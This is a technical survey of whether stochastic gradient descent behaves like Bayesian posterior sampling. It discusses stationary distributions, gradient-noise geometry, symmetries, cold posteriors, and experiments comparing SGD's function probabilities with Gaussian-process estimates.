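Small steps also make the sampler slow. At a rate of 0.002, the influence of the starting point takes about 50,000 steps, or 500 passes through the data, to fade in the flat direction. Welling and Teh acknowledge that this slowness limits the method, and they also recommend preconditioning. *Tuning-Free Sampling via Optimization on the Space of Probability Measures* (2025) reports that, in a logistic regression test, small steps explored slowly and gave samples that were too narrowly spread, while large steps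 made the chain diverge. The best step size depended on the batch size.

Welling and Teh's algorithm also doesn't require the loss to be a single quadratic bowl. They tested it on a two-parameter model whose posterior has two separate peaks, and after 10,000 passes through 100 data points, the samples reproduced the posterior very accurately. The analysis of constant-rate SGD covers only the area around one minimum, so it doesn't predict how often SGD would visit the other.

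### Tests on regression models

Mandt and colleagues tested their theory on three real data sets. They used linear regression to predict wine ratings (4,898 examples, 11 features) and a property of proteins (45,730 examples, 8 features), and logistic regression for skin segmentation, a two-way classification task (245,057 examples, 3 features). The covariance of the SGD positions agreed very well with what the covariance equation predicts.

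They also measured the KL divergence from each method's samples to the posterior, where lower is better:

| Method | Wine | Protein | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with the best single rate | 18.7 | 1,000.9 | 0.471 |
| SGD with a diagonal preconditioner | 14.0 | 678.4 | 0.921 |
| SGD with a full preconditioner | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.005 |
| Langevin dynamics | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.905 |

The theory predicts the distribution of SGD well, but that distribution is often far from the posterior. On the protein data, plain SGD has a divergence from the posterior of about 1,000 even at its best learning rate, with only a handful of weights. The full preconditioner removes almost all of this divergence, which supports Mandt and colleagues' conclusion that the preconditioner matters more than the artificial noise in samplers such as Langevin dynamics. They ran Langevin dynamics at the largest stable rate, so smaller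 steps might have brought it closer to the posterior, though more slowly.

On the skin data, the best diagonal preconditioner has about twice the divergence of the best single learning rate. The theory rules this out, because a single rate is a special case of a diagonal preconditioner. Either the assumptions or the estimates of the noise must be somewhat off there. The wine data have few examples, so the posterior is broad and matching it takes a larger learning rate. The small-step assumption is then less accurate, and even the full preconditioner does not match the posterior exactly.

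All three models are regressions with a dozen weights or fewer and a single minimum. The results are good evidence for the covariance equation in that setting, but they do not test it on neural networks.

### Temperature, batch size and broad minima

Smith and Le apply the temperature argument to networks, where the loss has many minima. They ask which minimum SGD will choose. A sample from the posterior lands in the area around a given minimum with a probability proportional to that minimum's evidence, the part of the total evidence that comes from the area. For a roughly quadratic minimum at θ₀,

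evidence ≈ exp(−n × L(θ₀)) × product over all directions of √(λ/λᵢ)

where λᵢ is the curvature of the summed loss in direction i and λ is the curvature that the prior contributes. The evidence is high if the minimum is deep or broad. Stretching the scale of a weight changes its curvature, but it changes the prior's curvature by the same factor, so the evidence stays the same.

Suppose a network with one weight has a sharp minimum and a broad one. The sharp minimum has a summed loss lower by 1, but its curvature is 100 times larger. At temperature 1, the broad minimum is favoured by √100 / e, or 3.7 to 1. At temperature 10, it is favoured by 9 to 1, and at temperature 0.1 the sharp one is favoured by about 2,200 to 1. Free fitness in a finite population involves the same trade-off, with the number of mutational routes in place of breadth.

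Smith and Le define a noise scale for SGD, g = η(n/B − 1), or roughly ηn/B. If the gradient noise were constant and equal in all directions, SGD would be Langevin dynamics at a temperature proportional to g. For one weight the temperature is gc/2, the same formula as before. They predict an ideal noise scale, because SGD stays in sharp minima when there is too little noise and can't settle in deep ones when there is too much. For a given learning rate, the predicted ideal batch size is therefore proportional to ηn.

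To test this, they trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, with momentum of 0.9. Accuracy on new images peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size was proportional to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and it grew with momentum as predicted. In a further experiment with more images, the best batch size was proportional to the training set size once that exceeded about 20,000. Above a learning rate of about 3, accuracy fell even at the best batch size. They attribute this to the steps being too large for the continuous approximation.

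These experiments support the claim that performance depends on ηn/B, but they are weaker evidence for the Bayesian explanation. They measured accuracy, not the distribution of the weights, and any theory in which accuracy depends on the amount of noise would predict the same scaling. The main experiments also used no penalty on large weights, so λ is zero and the evidence formula cannot compare the minima. When Smith and Le added a penalty, the accuracy gap between small and large batches shrank significantly.

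"A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent" also tests the link between Bayesian evidence and generalisation without relying on SGD noise. Logistic regression on 800 images of zeros and ones fitted the training labels perfectly, even when the labels were random. With true labels, the penalty strength that gave the highest evidence also gave the most accurate probabilities on new images. With random labels, the trained model always had lower evidence than random guessing. This is a good argument that the evidence identifies models that generalise, but showing that SGD favours minima with high evidence requires a separate argument.

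Many later accounts write the temperature as proportional to η/B, without n, because they measure it against the average loss, which gives ηc/(2B). Measured against the summed loss that defines the posterior, the temperature is n times larger. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that the η/B rule holds in special cases, such as when the noise is about equal in all directions. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) infers the temperature from the training loss and the estimated entropy of the weights at different fixed learning rates, rather than deriving it from the noise, and finds that it rises steadily with the learning rate.

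### The result as a premise

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use the link between SGD and the posterior to study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later, often abruptly, starts to do well on new data. They argue that the memorising and generalising solutions lie in different low-loss regions, and that the posterior favours the generalising region because it is less complex in a precise geometric sense. To explain why the posterior's preference matters for training, they cite Mandt and colleagues for the claim that noisy constant-step SGD can often be approximated by Langevin dynamics or a tempered posterior.

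Their appendix states the condition that the gradient noise must be the same in all directions. It also gives the temperature as proportional to η/(nB), but the process it describes has a temperature of about ηn/(2B) relative to the posterior, which rises with n. A bigger problem is that their theory is for minima where the loss is completely flat in some directions, while the fourth assumption of Mandt and colleagues requires the loss to curve upwards in all directions, so the derivation does not cover the networks they study. In their experiments with modular addition, the estimated complexity of the solution fell as accuracy on new data rose, which fits the idea that SGD moves towards regions the posterior favours. They acknowledge that a complete theoretical connection between the posterior and SGD remains open.

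## Why SGD in deep networks departs from the posterior

Constant-rate SGD can match a posterior near a single quadratic minimum if the learning rates suit the gradient noise. Deep networks rarely meet these conditions. Their gradient noise is absent in most directions, and many weight settings compute the same function. Training also stops long before SGD has explored other weight settings.

### Uneven gradient noise

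Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, work out what SGD minimises when its noise is uneven. They prove that in the long run the distribution of the weights has the lowest possible value of

(average of Φ) − (η/2B) × entropy

where Φ, which they call the potential, is a function of the weights. The Boltzmann distribution solves the same trade-off, so SGD acts like a physical system with energy Φ and temperature η/2B. If Φ were the loss, SGD would sample from a tempered posterior. Chaudhari and Soatto prove that, up to a constant factor, Φ equals the loss only if the noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point.

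The trade-off alone is not very informative, because Φ is defined as −η/2B times the logarithm of the stationary distribution, and any process with a stationary distribution minimises a free energy defined in this way. Iwasa's index for free fitness has the same weakness. The important quantity is how far Φ is from the loss.

The earlier example with two weights shows the difference. Its curvatures are 1 and 0.01, and the noise in each direction is proportional to the curvature. The two functions are then

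loss = ½ × (θ₁² + 0.01 × θ₂²)

Φ = ½ × (θ₁² + θ₂²)

The loss is 100 times flatter in the second direction, but SGD spreads out as if both directions were equally steep.

Chaudhari and Soatto measured the noise in three small networks, two trained on MNIST digits and one on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The noise was more than negligible in only 0.3% to 2% of the directions in weight space, and its strength varied enormously among those directions. The noise hardly changed between 20% and 100% of the way through training, so Mandt and colleagues' assumption of constant noise was fairly accurate. Their full preconditioner can't be used, because it requires the inverse of the noise covariance C, which doesn't exist when 98% of directions have no noise.

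The gradient noise covariance C is computed from n gradients, one for each training example, so the noise spans at most n − 1 directions. A network with far more weights than training examples therefore has directions with no noise.

Uneven noise can also make the weights circulate. Suppose that two weights have curvatures of 1 and 3, and that their gradient noise is equally strong but positively correlated. The stationary distribution is a tilted ellipse, and the weights tend to travel around it in one direction. This breaks detailed balance, as the one-way mutation cycle from A to B to C did in the finite population. In the example with curvatures 1 and 0.01, the noise is very uneven but the weights do not circulate, because the axes of the noise line up with those of the curvature. Chaudhari and Soatto's claim that such a circulating force is present whenever the noise is uneven is therefore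 too strong.

To look for loops, they trained a small network on shrunken MNIST images for 100,000 passes through the data and discarded the first 1,000. The changes in the weights had slow periodic components, and the weights were correlated with their values from long before. The gradient over the whole data set shrank only about threefold during the run. This is good evidence that the weights were not just jittering around a minimum, but weaker evidence for closed loops. A slow drift across a nearly flat region would produce similar results, and the shrinking gradient suggests that the weights were still drifting.

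### When the network fits every example

The noise can also vanish. Take a model with one weight w and output w × x, and two training examples, x = 1 with target 3 and x = 2 with target 6. At w = 3, the model fits both examples exactly, so the gradient is zero on every batch and SGD stays there once it reaches that point. The posterior over w still has a standard deviation of about 0.45, assuming a flat prior and a likelihood with unit-variance errors.

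Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, derive a similar result for deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices. These networks learn the features of the data one after another, strongest first. Under simplifying assumptions about how the layers line up, the long-run distribution of each feature is a single point if the training targets contain no noise, and roughly a Boltzmann distribution if they do. Whether SGD resembles a posterior sampler can therefore depend on the data as well as the algorithm.

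The noise along a feature peaks before the network has fully learned that feature, then dies away. The noise affects how long each stage takes but not the order of the stages. In experiments, the same pattern appeared even without the simplifying assumptions. Corlouer and colleagues also cite earlier work on minima with flat directions, where SGD can get stuck at one point. A Bayesian learner would spread its probability along the flat direction.

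### Flat directions and symmetry

At a flat minimum, where the loss rises more slowly than the square of the distance, SGD on a single weight with constant noise still samples from a tempered posterior, at the same temperature ηnc/(2B) as before. The Gaussian formula no longer applies, however. *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (2026) shows that if the loss near the minimum rises as the power m of the distance, the spread of SGD is proportional to η^(1/m). Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 10,000 therefore shrinks the spread 100-fold at a quadratic minimum but only 10-fold at a fourth-power one.

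The interpretation of SGD as approximate posterior sampling breaks down when a symmetry makes the loss completely flat along a curve. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2025) studies a network with two weights in a row, u and w, whose output is uwx and whose loss on an example is (uwx − y)². Doubling u and halving w leaves the output unchanged, so the loss is lowest along a whole curve where uw has its best value.

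Write g for the slope of the batch loss with respect to the product uw. By the chain rule, the slope for u is gw and the slope for w is gu. One step gives

u(new) = u − ηgw

w(new) = w − ηgu

Squaring both and subtracting cancels the middle terms:

u(new)² − w(new)² = (u² − w²) × (1 − η²g²)

Plain gradient descent uses the slope over all the data, which falls to zero as the weights reach the curve. With small steps, the factor that multiplies u² − w² at each update stays close to 1, and in the limit of infinitely small steps u² − w² is exactly conserved. SGD uses the slope on a random batch, which keeps fluctuating even on the curve, so every step shrinks the difference a little and in the long run it disappears. In continuous time, u² − w² decays at a rate of η/B times the variance of the slope on one example.

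Langevin dynamics adds separate noise to u and w, so the noise can push the weights along the flat curve, which batch noise cannot do because it acts through g. The average of u² − w² stays the same, but its spread grows without limit unless a prior penalises large weights.

For example, let x always be 1 and let y be 0 or 2 with equal probability, so that the best product is uw = 1. Training starts at u = 2 and w = 0.5, where u² − w² is 3.75. Gradient descent stays there because the average slope is already zero. With SGD at a batch size of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the slope g is about 2 or −2 at each step, so u² − w² shrinks by about 0.04% per step. After 10,000 steps, u² − w² is typically below 0.07, and u and w are both close to 1.

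Ziyin and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence between SGD's distribution and the posterior is infinite. With a Gaussian prior, the posterior spreads over the whole plane of values of u and w. In the long run, SGD is inside any strip around the lines where u² = w² with probability 1, however thin the strip is, while the strip's posterior probability shrinks towards zero with its width. The KL divergence from SGD's distribution to the posterior is at least ln(1/posterior probability of the strip). This bound is 13.8 if the strip has a posterior probability of one in a million and 27.6 if it has one in a trillion, and it grows without limit as the strip narrows. The divergence from the posterior to SGD's distribution is also infinite, because the posterior assigns probability to regions where SGD's distribution has none.

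This is correct for the long-run distribution, but the infinite value overstates the practical difference because a finite run ends close to the line, not exactly on it. More importantly, u = 2 with w = 0.5 computes the same function as u = w = 1, so two distributions over the weights could disagree completely about u² − w² and still give identical predictions.

However, Ziyin and colleagues also find a departure in the product uw, which affects predictions. In one of their examples, the targets are y = kx + noise. If k = 1 and both x and the noise have unit variance, their formula puts the most probable product at about 1 − 3η/B for small learning rates, instead of the best value of 1. Above η/B = 1/3, both weights collapse to zero and the network learns nothing. With a batch size of 1, that threshold is a learning rate of 1/3, and the small-step approximation behind the result is doubtful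 at that size.

The symmetry is common in real networks. In a network with ReLU units, which output either their input or zero, scaling up the weights going into a unit and scaling down the weights coming out of it by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. Ziyin and colleagues show that SGD then balances the gradient noise of the two layers, though their weights need not be equal. In a two-layer ReLU network trained on synthetic data, the noise terms balanced as predicted, and the sizes of the two layers became roughly equal. Ziyin and colleagues suggest removing symmetries from the loss before using SGD for approximate Bayesian inference.

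### Runs that are too short

Whether the stationary distribution describes training with a small learning rate depends on the order in which one takes two limits.

In the example with u and w, suppose training time, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, is fixed at 100. The difference u² − w² then falls from 3.75 to about 0.07 with a learning rate of 0.01, to 2.5 with 0.001 and to 3.6 with 0.0001. If the learning rate goes to zero first, SGD behaves like gradient descent and keeps its starting difference. If time goes to infinity first, the difference goes to zero at every learning rate and remains zero when the learning rate then shrinks. Ziyin and colleagues therefore say that the two limits cannot be exchanged.

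The order also matters for Langevin dynamics when a barrier separates two minima, because the time to cross it grows roughly as exp(barrier height/T). If the barrier is 10 units high in summed loss, this factor is about 22,000 at T = 1 and about 10⁴³ at T = 0.1. At a low temperature, a long but finite run stays at the minimum it reached first, while the stationary distribution puts nearly all its probability on the deepest one. Large populations are similarly slow to cross fitness valleys.

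In the long run, SGD may not favour the deepest minimum of the loss. According to *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (2026), the stationary distribution approaches exp(−V/η) as the learning rate η shrinks. The function V comes from the theory of rare events and depends on the noise as well as the loss. The weights end up at the lowest points of V, but only if time goes to infinity before the learning rate goes to zero.

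In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) argue that researchers should stop expecting samplers to cover the whole posterior of a neural network. Existing guarantees for Langevin methods assume that the gradient doesn't grow too fast far from the minimum, and this assumption fails even for deep linear networks. The loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so with two or more layers the gradient grows faster than the weights do.

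In the two-weight network, let the loss be (uw − 1)², the learning rate 0.01 and u = w. Starting from 11, noiseless gradient steps take both weights to about −15, then 57, then −3,700. Steps that start below about 10 in magnitude don't diverge. Gaussian noise can in principle produce a jump of any size, so a sampler that runs for long enough will eventually reach the region where the steps diverge, and a very long run therefore makes the sampler worse.

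Hitchcock and Hoogland propose testing whether samplers reproduce the shape of the posterior near one trained solution. The test uses the volume of weight space where the loss is within ε of its minimum. This volume shrinks as a power of ε, and they call the exponent the local learning coefficient. The coefficient is half the number of weights at an ordinary quadratic minimum and smaller at a degenerate one. For the loss (uw − 1)², it is 1/2 instead of 1 because the loss rises in only one of the two directions. One can estimate the coefficient from samples because, on average, the summed loss exceeds its minimum by roughly the coefficient times the temperature.

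One benchmark compared five sampling algorithms on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, where the true local learning coefficient is known and the estimates can be checked against it. The most accurate was Langevin dynamics with a preconditioner that sets each weight's step size from the recent size of its gradients. Samplers can therefore recover information about the local posterior even where theory gives no guarantee. The benchmark doesn't test plain SGD as a sampler, and it starts from a known solution, so it doesn't show which solution training would reach.

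### A fitted temperature and an ideal gas

Although the derivation from Langevin dynamics fails, SGD may still resemble a system with a temperature. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* tests the hypothesis that training at a fixed learning rate minimises

F = (average training loss) − T × (entropy of the weights)

for some temperature T that rises with the learning rate. The experiments used a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in two sizes, with 8 and 64 channels. Each run had a batch size of 128 and lasted 1.6 million steps. The weights stayed on a sphere of fixed radius, because the layers normalise their inputs in a way that makes only the direction of the weights matter.

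At each learning rate, the researchers measured the loss after it settled and estimated the entropy from the distances between 1,000 successive points along the run. They then calculated T as the change in loss divided by the change in entropy between neighbouring learning rates.

The small network, which couldn't memorise all the training images, behaved as the hypothesis predicts. Loss and entropy rose with the learning rate, and so did T, roughly as a power law. The large network gave similar results for learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01. At lower rates, its loss and entropy kept falling throughout the run and the estimated temperature decayed towards zero. This is consistent with noise that vanishes when the network fits every example.

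The test is easier to pass than it sounds because it compares each distribution only with those from other learning rates, whereas a true Boltzmann distribution has a lower free energy than every alternative. In the two-weight example with curvatures 1 and 0.01, SGD with a learning rate of 0.02 samples at temperature 1 in the steep direction and 0.01 in the flat one. The fitted temperature is the average of the two, 0.505. This fitted temperature rises in proportion to the learning rate, and the free energy is lowest at exactly the right rate, so the hypothesis passes perfectly even though no single temperature describes the distribution. The entropy estimate is also rough, since 1,000 points are very few in a space with so many dimensions. The experiments do establish a regular trade-off between loss and spread.

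Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, extend the comparison to networks whose weight vector can change in length. Only the vector's direction affects the output, so the gradient is always at right angles to the vector. By Pythagoras's theorem, every gradient step makes the vector longer. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, makes it shorter. The vector's length, or radius r, settles where the two effects balance.

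They treat the weight decay λ as the pressure p and r²/2 as the volume V. The temperature T is half the variance of the gradient noise times an effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by r². The balance then gives the ideal gas law,

pV = RT, with R = (D − 1)/2

where D is the number of weights. Suppose that D is 10,001, T is 0.0001, λ is 0.01 and the effective learning rate is fixed. The volume is then 5,000 × 0.0001 / 0.01 = 50, so the radius is 10. Doubling the weight decay halves the volume and reduces the radius to 7.1.

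If the noise is equally strong in every direction on the sphere, as Sadrtdinov and colleagues assume, the directions of the weights follow a Boltzmann distribution. They report that their framework accurately predicts how entropy changes with the learning rate and weight decay in real networks, which supports the thermodynamic description. The gas law is weaker evidence for a Boltzmann distribution, because the balance between growth and shrinkage depends only on the total noise. Noise confined to 1% of directions would give the same radius if its total strength were the same and stayed constant.

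### Trained networks against sampled posteriors

A more direct approach is to sample from a network's posterior as carefully as possible and compare its predictions with those of an ordinary trained network. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) did this with Markov chain methods and found that the posterior predicted systematically worse than single networks trained by SGD. Sampling from a cold posterior, with a temperature well below 1, improved the predictions significantly. The main tests used a ResNet-20 image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a text model on film reviews.

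The average prediction of many posterior samples has a log loss no higher than the average log loss of the samples themselves. If a single SGD solution has a lower log loss than this combined prediction, it also does better than the samples do on average, so it is unlikely to be a typical draw from the posterior. That would be evidence against the claim that SGD samples from the posterior.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reached a different conclusion. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a compute-intensive sampler that takes gradients over the full data set, on the same text model and a close variant of the image classifier. At temperature 1, the posterior predicted better than SGD, and on the text model it also beat an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. The researchers attributed the cold posterior effect mainly to data augmentation, and the effect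 disappeared when they turned augmentation off. Augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as crops and mirror images, and it is unclear how much evidence each copy should count for.

Later work found several causes. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior in the Cold Posterior Effect* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of these three factors alone, where curation means selecting unusually clear examples for the data set. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that the conditions under which the effect appears have been hard to pin down. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect always implies underfitting, where the posterior at temperature 1 doesn't fit the data closely enough. On that account, the effect is a sign of a poorly chosen prior or likelihood and is little evidence about SGD.

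Even the computationally intensive Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples for the image classifier may not cover the posterior. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed these samples on corrupted images. Accuracy differed between chains by up to 8% on some corruptions, far more than it varied within a chain, so the chains had probably explored different regions of the posterior.

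The better performance of the posterior in the 2021 tests doesn't show that SGD fails to sample from it, because an average over many good draws usually beats a single draw from the same distribution. All these tests compare predictions, and none checks whether SGD reaches different solutions with the probabilities the posterior gives them.

### Theories of Langevin training

Many theories that describe trained networks as samples from a posterior are about Langevin training. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam et al., 2025), for example, develops a theory of the posterior of two-layer networks and tests it on networks trained with the gradient over the full data set plus Gaussian noise. A refined version of the theory accurately predicts how well these networks perform on new data, including the amount of data at which they abruptly begin to learn the relevant features.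 These results support the theory for Langevin training, but they don't test the effect of batch noise, which is absent from this kind of training.

*A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) also interprets its posterior as the stationary distribution of Langevin training. It describes the update as identical to plain SGD except that the noise is independent and identically distributed. This is a large difference, because SGD's batch noise depends on the current weights, is absent in most directions, and can vanish when the network fits the data.

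Such theories can still predict what ordinary training does. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derives the posterior for a small attention network whose task is to copy the previous item in a sequence. Language models use attention to select which earlier words to draw on. The theory predicts that, at around 300 training sequences, the most probable attention pattern changes suddenly from attending to everything equally to attending to the previous item. This jump occurred both with Bayesian sampling and with Adam, a common variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. The theory does not guarantee that an optimiser will reach the most probable pattern, but in this case Adam did.

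## Whether SGD picks functions with their Bayesian probability

SGD could fail to sample weights from the posterior and still pick functions with about their Bayesian probability, because many weight settings compute the same function, as in the earlier network with output uwx. This weaker claim is that SGD reaches each function about as often as we would by drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the training data.

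Suppose that 100 of a small network's possible weight settings fit the training data. Of these, 90 label a new photograph "cat" and 10 label it "dog". If all settings are equally probable beforehand, the Bayesian probability of "cat" is 90%. If SGD picks functions with their Bayesian probability, about 90% of training runs will end with "cat". It doesn't matter which of the 90 settings those runs reach, even if they all reach the same one.

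### Simple functions take up more of weight space

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied how a network's weights map to functions. Their test network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. The inputs can take 2⁷ = 128 combinations of values, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew random weights up to 10 billion times and counted how often each function came up.

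The function ranked r in frequency had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one came up in roughly 1% of the 10 billion draws. If all functions were equally probable, that many draws would almost certainly contain no repeats. If the 1/(89r) curve also holds for functions too rare to sample, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

The common functions were simple. A function in this experiment is a string of 128 zeros and ones, and a string that compresses well has low complexity. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. This fits a general bound from information theory,

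P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the approximate complexity of the function and a and b are constants that depend on the map. The bound doesn't prove that any map is biased. If there is a bias, the bound gives its form, so the evidence for the bias itself comes from the experiments. The pattern also appeared in a convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

A bias towards simple functions helps if the task has a simple answer. When the target was a complex, random function, the small network did badly on new inputs after training.

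Valle Pérez and colleagues turned the bias into a guarantee. Let P(S) be the probability that random weights fit all n training examples. For functions drawn from the posterior, with confidence 1 − δ, the average error on new data satisfies

−ln(1 − error) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2n/δ)] / (n − 1)

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the error is at most 5% if the probability P(S) that random weights fit every example is 10⁻²¹⁷. If random weights did no better than coin flips, P(S) would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the bound would be 50%, which is useless. The bound can therefore guarantee good predictions even when P(S) is so small that random weights would never fit all the examples in practice.

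The guarantee holds for draws from the posterior. To apply it to training, they informally assumed that SGD "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly".

### Counting where training runs end

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested that assumption by counting. Because networks can't be compared on every possible image, the researchers defined a function by the labels a network gives to a fixed test set. All the tasks had two classes, so with 100 test images a function is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) of these functions fit the training data.

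To measure SGD's probabilities, they trained the same network between 10,000 and a million times, each time from new random weights. Each run stopped after the first pass through the data that ended with every training example classified correctly. A function's SGD probability is the share of runs that ended with it.

Bayes's rule, with a likelihood of 1 for functions that fit the training data and 0 for the rest, gives each function that fits a Bayesian probability of P(f)/P(S). One could estimate this by drawing random weights and keeping those that fit, but with 10,000 training examples almost none would. Mingard and colleagues instead used the fact that the outputs of a very wide network with random weights follow a joint Gaussian distribution on any set of inputs, with covariances that depend only on the inputs and the architecture. Statisticians call this a Gaussian process. A formula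 then gives the distribution of the outputs on the test images given the training labels, and one can sample from it without drawing any weights. Outputs above zero count as one class and the rest as the other.

This works directly if the loss is the squared error. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, they needed a further approximation.

| Task | Network | Training examples | Test examples | Average error of trained networks |
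|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, odd or even | Fully connected | 10,000 | 100 | 1.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two groups of clothing | Fully connected | 10,000 | 100 | 2.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two groups of clothing | Convolutional | 10,000 | 100 | 2.3% |
| IMDb film reviews, positive or negative | LSTM, a network for sequences | 45,000 | 50 | 4.3% |
| Ionosphere measurements | Fully connected | 301 | 50 | 4.6% |

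The agreement was closest on MNIST, with a million runs of SGD and a million samples from the Gaussian process. The functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the Bayesian probability. A few tens of functions out of 10³⁰ accounted for 90% of the probability in each case. For these common functions, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten, while the average probability of a function that fits is 10⁻³⁰. The correlation also held in the other tasks and with several variants of SGD, though it was weaker in the tasks that needed the extra approximation.

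The test is easier to pass than the number of functions with matching probabilities suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images are nearly independent, both for SGD and for the Gaussian process. Suppose that a network mislabels image A with probability 20% and image B with probability 10%, and always labels the other 98 test images correctly. If the errors are independent, these two error rates determine the probabilities of all four possible functions: 72%, 18%, 8% and 2%. With ten images that are sometimes mislabeled, ten error rates would determine the probabilities of 1,024 functions. Most of the agreement therefore comes from SGD and the Gaussian process mislabeling the same images at similar rates. This is still a meaningful result, because the SGD procedure makes no reference to a posterior.

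### Differences that remain

The probability that SGD finds a given function depends on the training settings, whereas the function's Bayesian probability does not. On MNIST with cross-entropy loss and the Adam optimiser, the average error was 1.13% with a batch size of 32, 2.20% with 128 and 2.67% with 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 reduced the error to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches did better. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order, and separate the question of why large networks generalise at all from the question of how to tune one that already does. The gap between 1% and 3% error is tiny compared with the roughly 50% error of nearly all the 10³⁰ functions, but the choice of batch size can still more than double a network's error.

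Mislabelled training data cause a much larger difference between SGD and Bayesian sampling. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the MNIST training labels, the average error was 5.8% for the Gaussian process and 13.4% for SGD. The functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of SGD's. SGD therefore found the functions that the posterior favours, but about three-quarters of its runs ended at functions that never appeared in the Bayesian sample.

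They explain this with the idea of a basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training ends at a given function. SGD's probability for a function is the size of its basin, while the Bayesian probability is the share of weight space that computes the function, which is a different region. If one function takes up 10²⁰ times more space than another, its basin is very probably larger too. If it takes up only twice as much, the path that training follows could easily reverse the order. Wrong labels make the posterior less concentrated, so the outcome depends more on smaller differences in volume. The agreement between SGD and the posterior results from a strongly biased map from weights to functions, and one shouldn't expect it for an arbitrary learning system.

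### Networks that learn features

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the approximation used by Mingard and colleagues requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues' fully connected networks on MNIST had 1,024 units per layer, which is wide but finite.

Width matters because in the infinitely wide limit that the Gaussian process describes, the hidden layers' features stay as they were at random initialisation, and only their combination adapts to the data. If a label depends on the product of two inputs out of 30, the Gaussian process for a fully connected network needs far more data than a network whose first layer can change until it responds mainly to those two inputs. The Gaussian process computes the similarity of two examples from their lengths and the angle between them, so all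 30 inputs count equally.

If SGD and the Gaussian process disagreed on such a task, SGD might be departing from the network's posterior, or the Gaussian process might be a poor estimate of that posterior. The posterior of a finite network can also involve learned features, as in the theory of Göring and colleagues. On MNIST the Gaussian process made slightly fewer errors than SGD (1.6% against 1.9%), so learned features gave no visible advantage there. The agreement between SGD and the Gaussian process is therefore weak evidence about tasks where learned features matter, including most of what large networks now do.

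### Fitting a network without gradients

Guess and check samples from the posterior exactly, for networks of any width, without using the Gaussian process. It draws random weights until a network fits the training data, which can take a lot of computation. With 32 training examples and two classes, a random labelling has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) defend the volume hypothesis, that networks generalise because good solutions take up more of weight space than bad ones. They tested guess and check and other gradient-free methods, which reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's when there were few training examples. They also showed in a toy example that bad solutions exist, by using SGD to fit 11 training examples while deliberately failing on five test examples. Ordinary SGD did not find such solutions.

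Peleg and Hein traced much of this match to a poor starting point for SGD. Chiang and colleagues drew each initial weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which produces large outputs. Once a network fits the data, large outputs make the loss tiny and the gradients vanish, so training stops almost at once. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, average accuracy on new images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard initialisation, SGD rose to 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same because rescaling a layer's weights doesn't change the labels. When they started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, it improved almost all of them.

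They found that wider networks helped SGD but not guess and check, and that extra depth generally hurt guess and check and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged. By contrast, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that in simple settings guess and check gets better with depth, though worse with width. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, also found a benefit from depth in a small network on a toy data set of spirals. Among the solutions that fit the training data, those with the most volume had very high test accuracy, which rose with depth.

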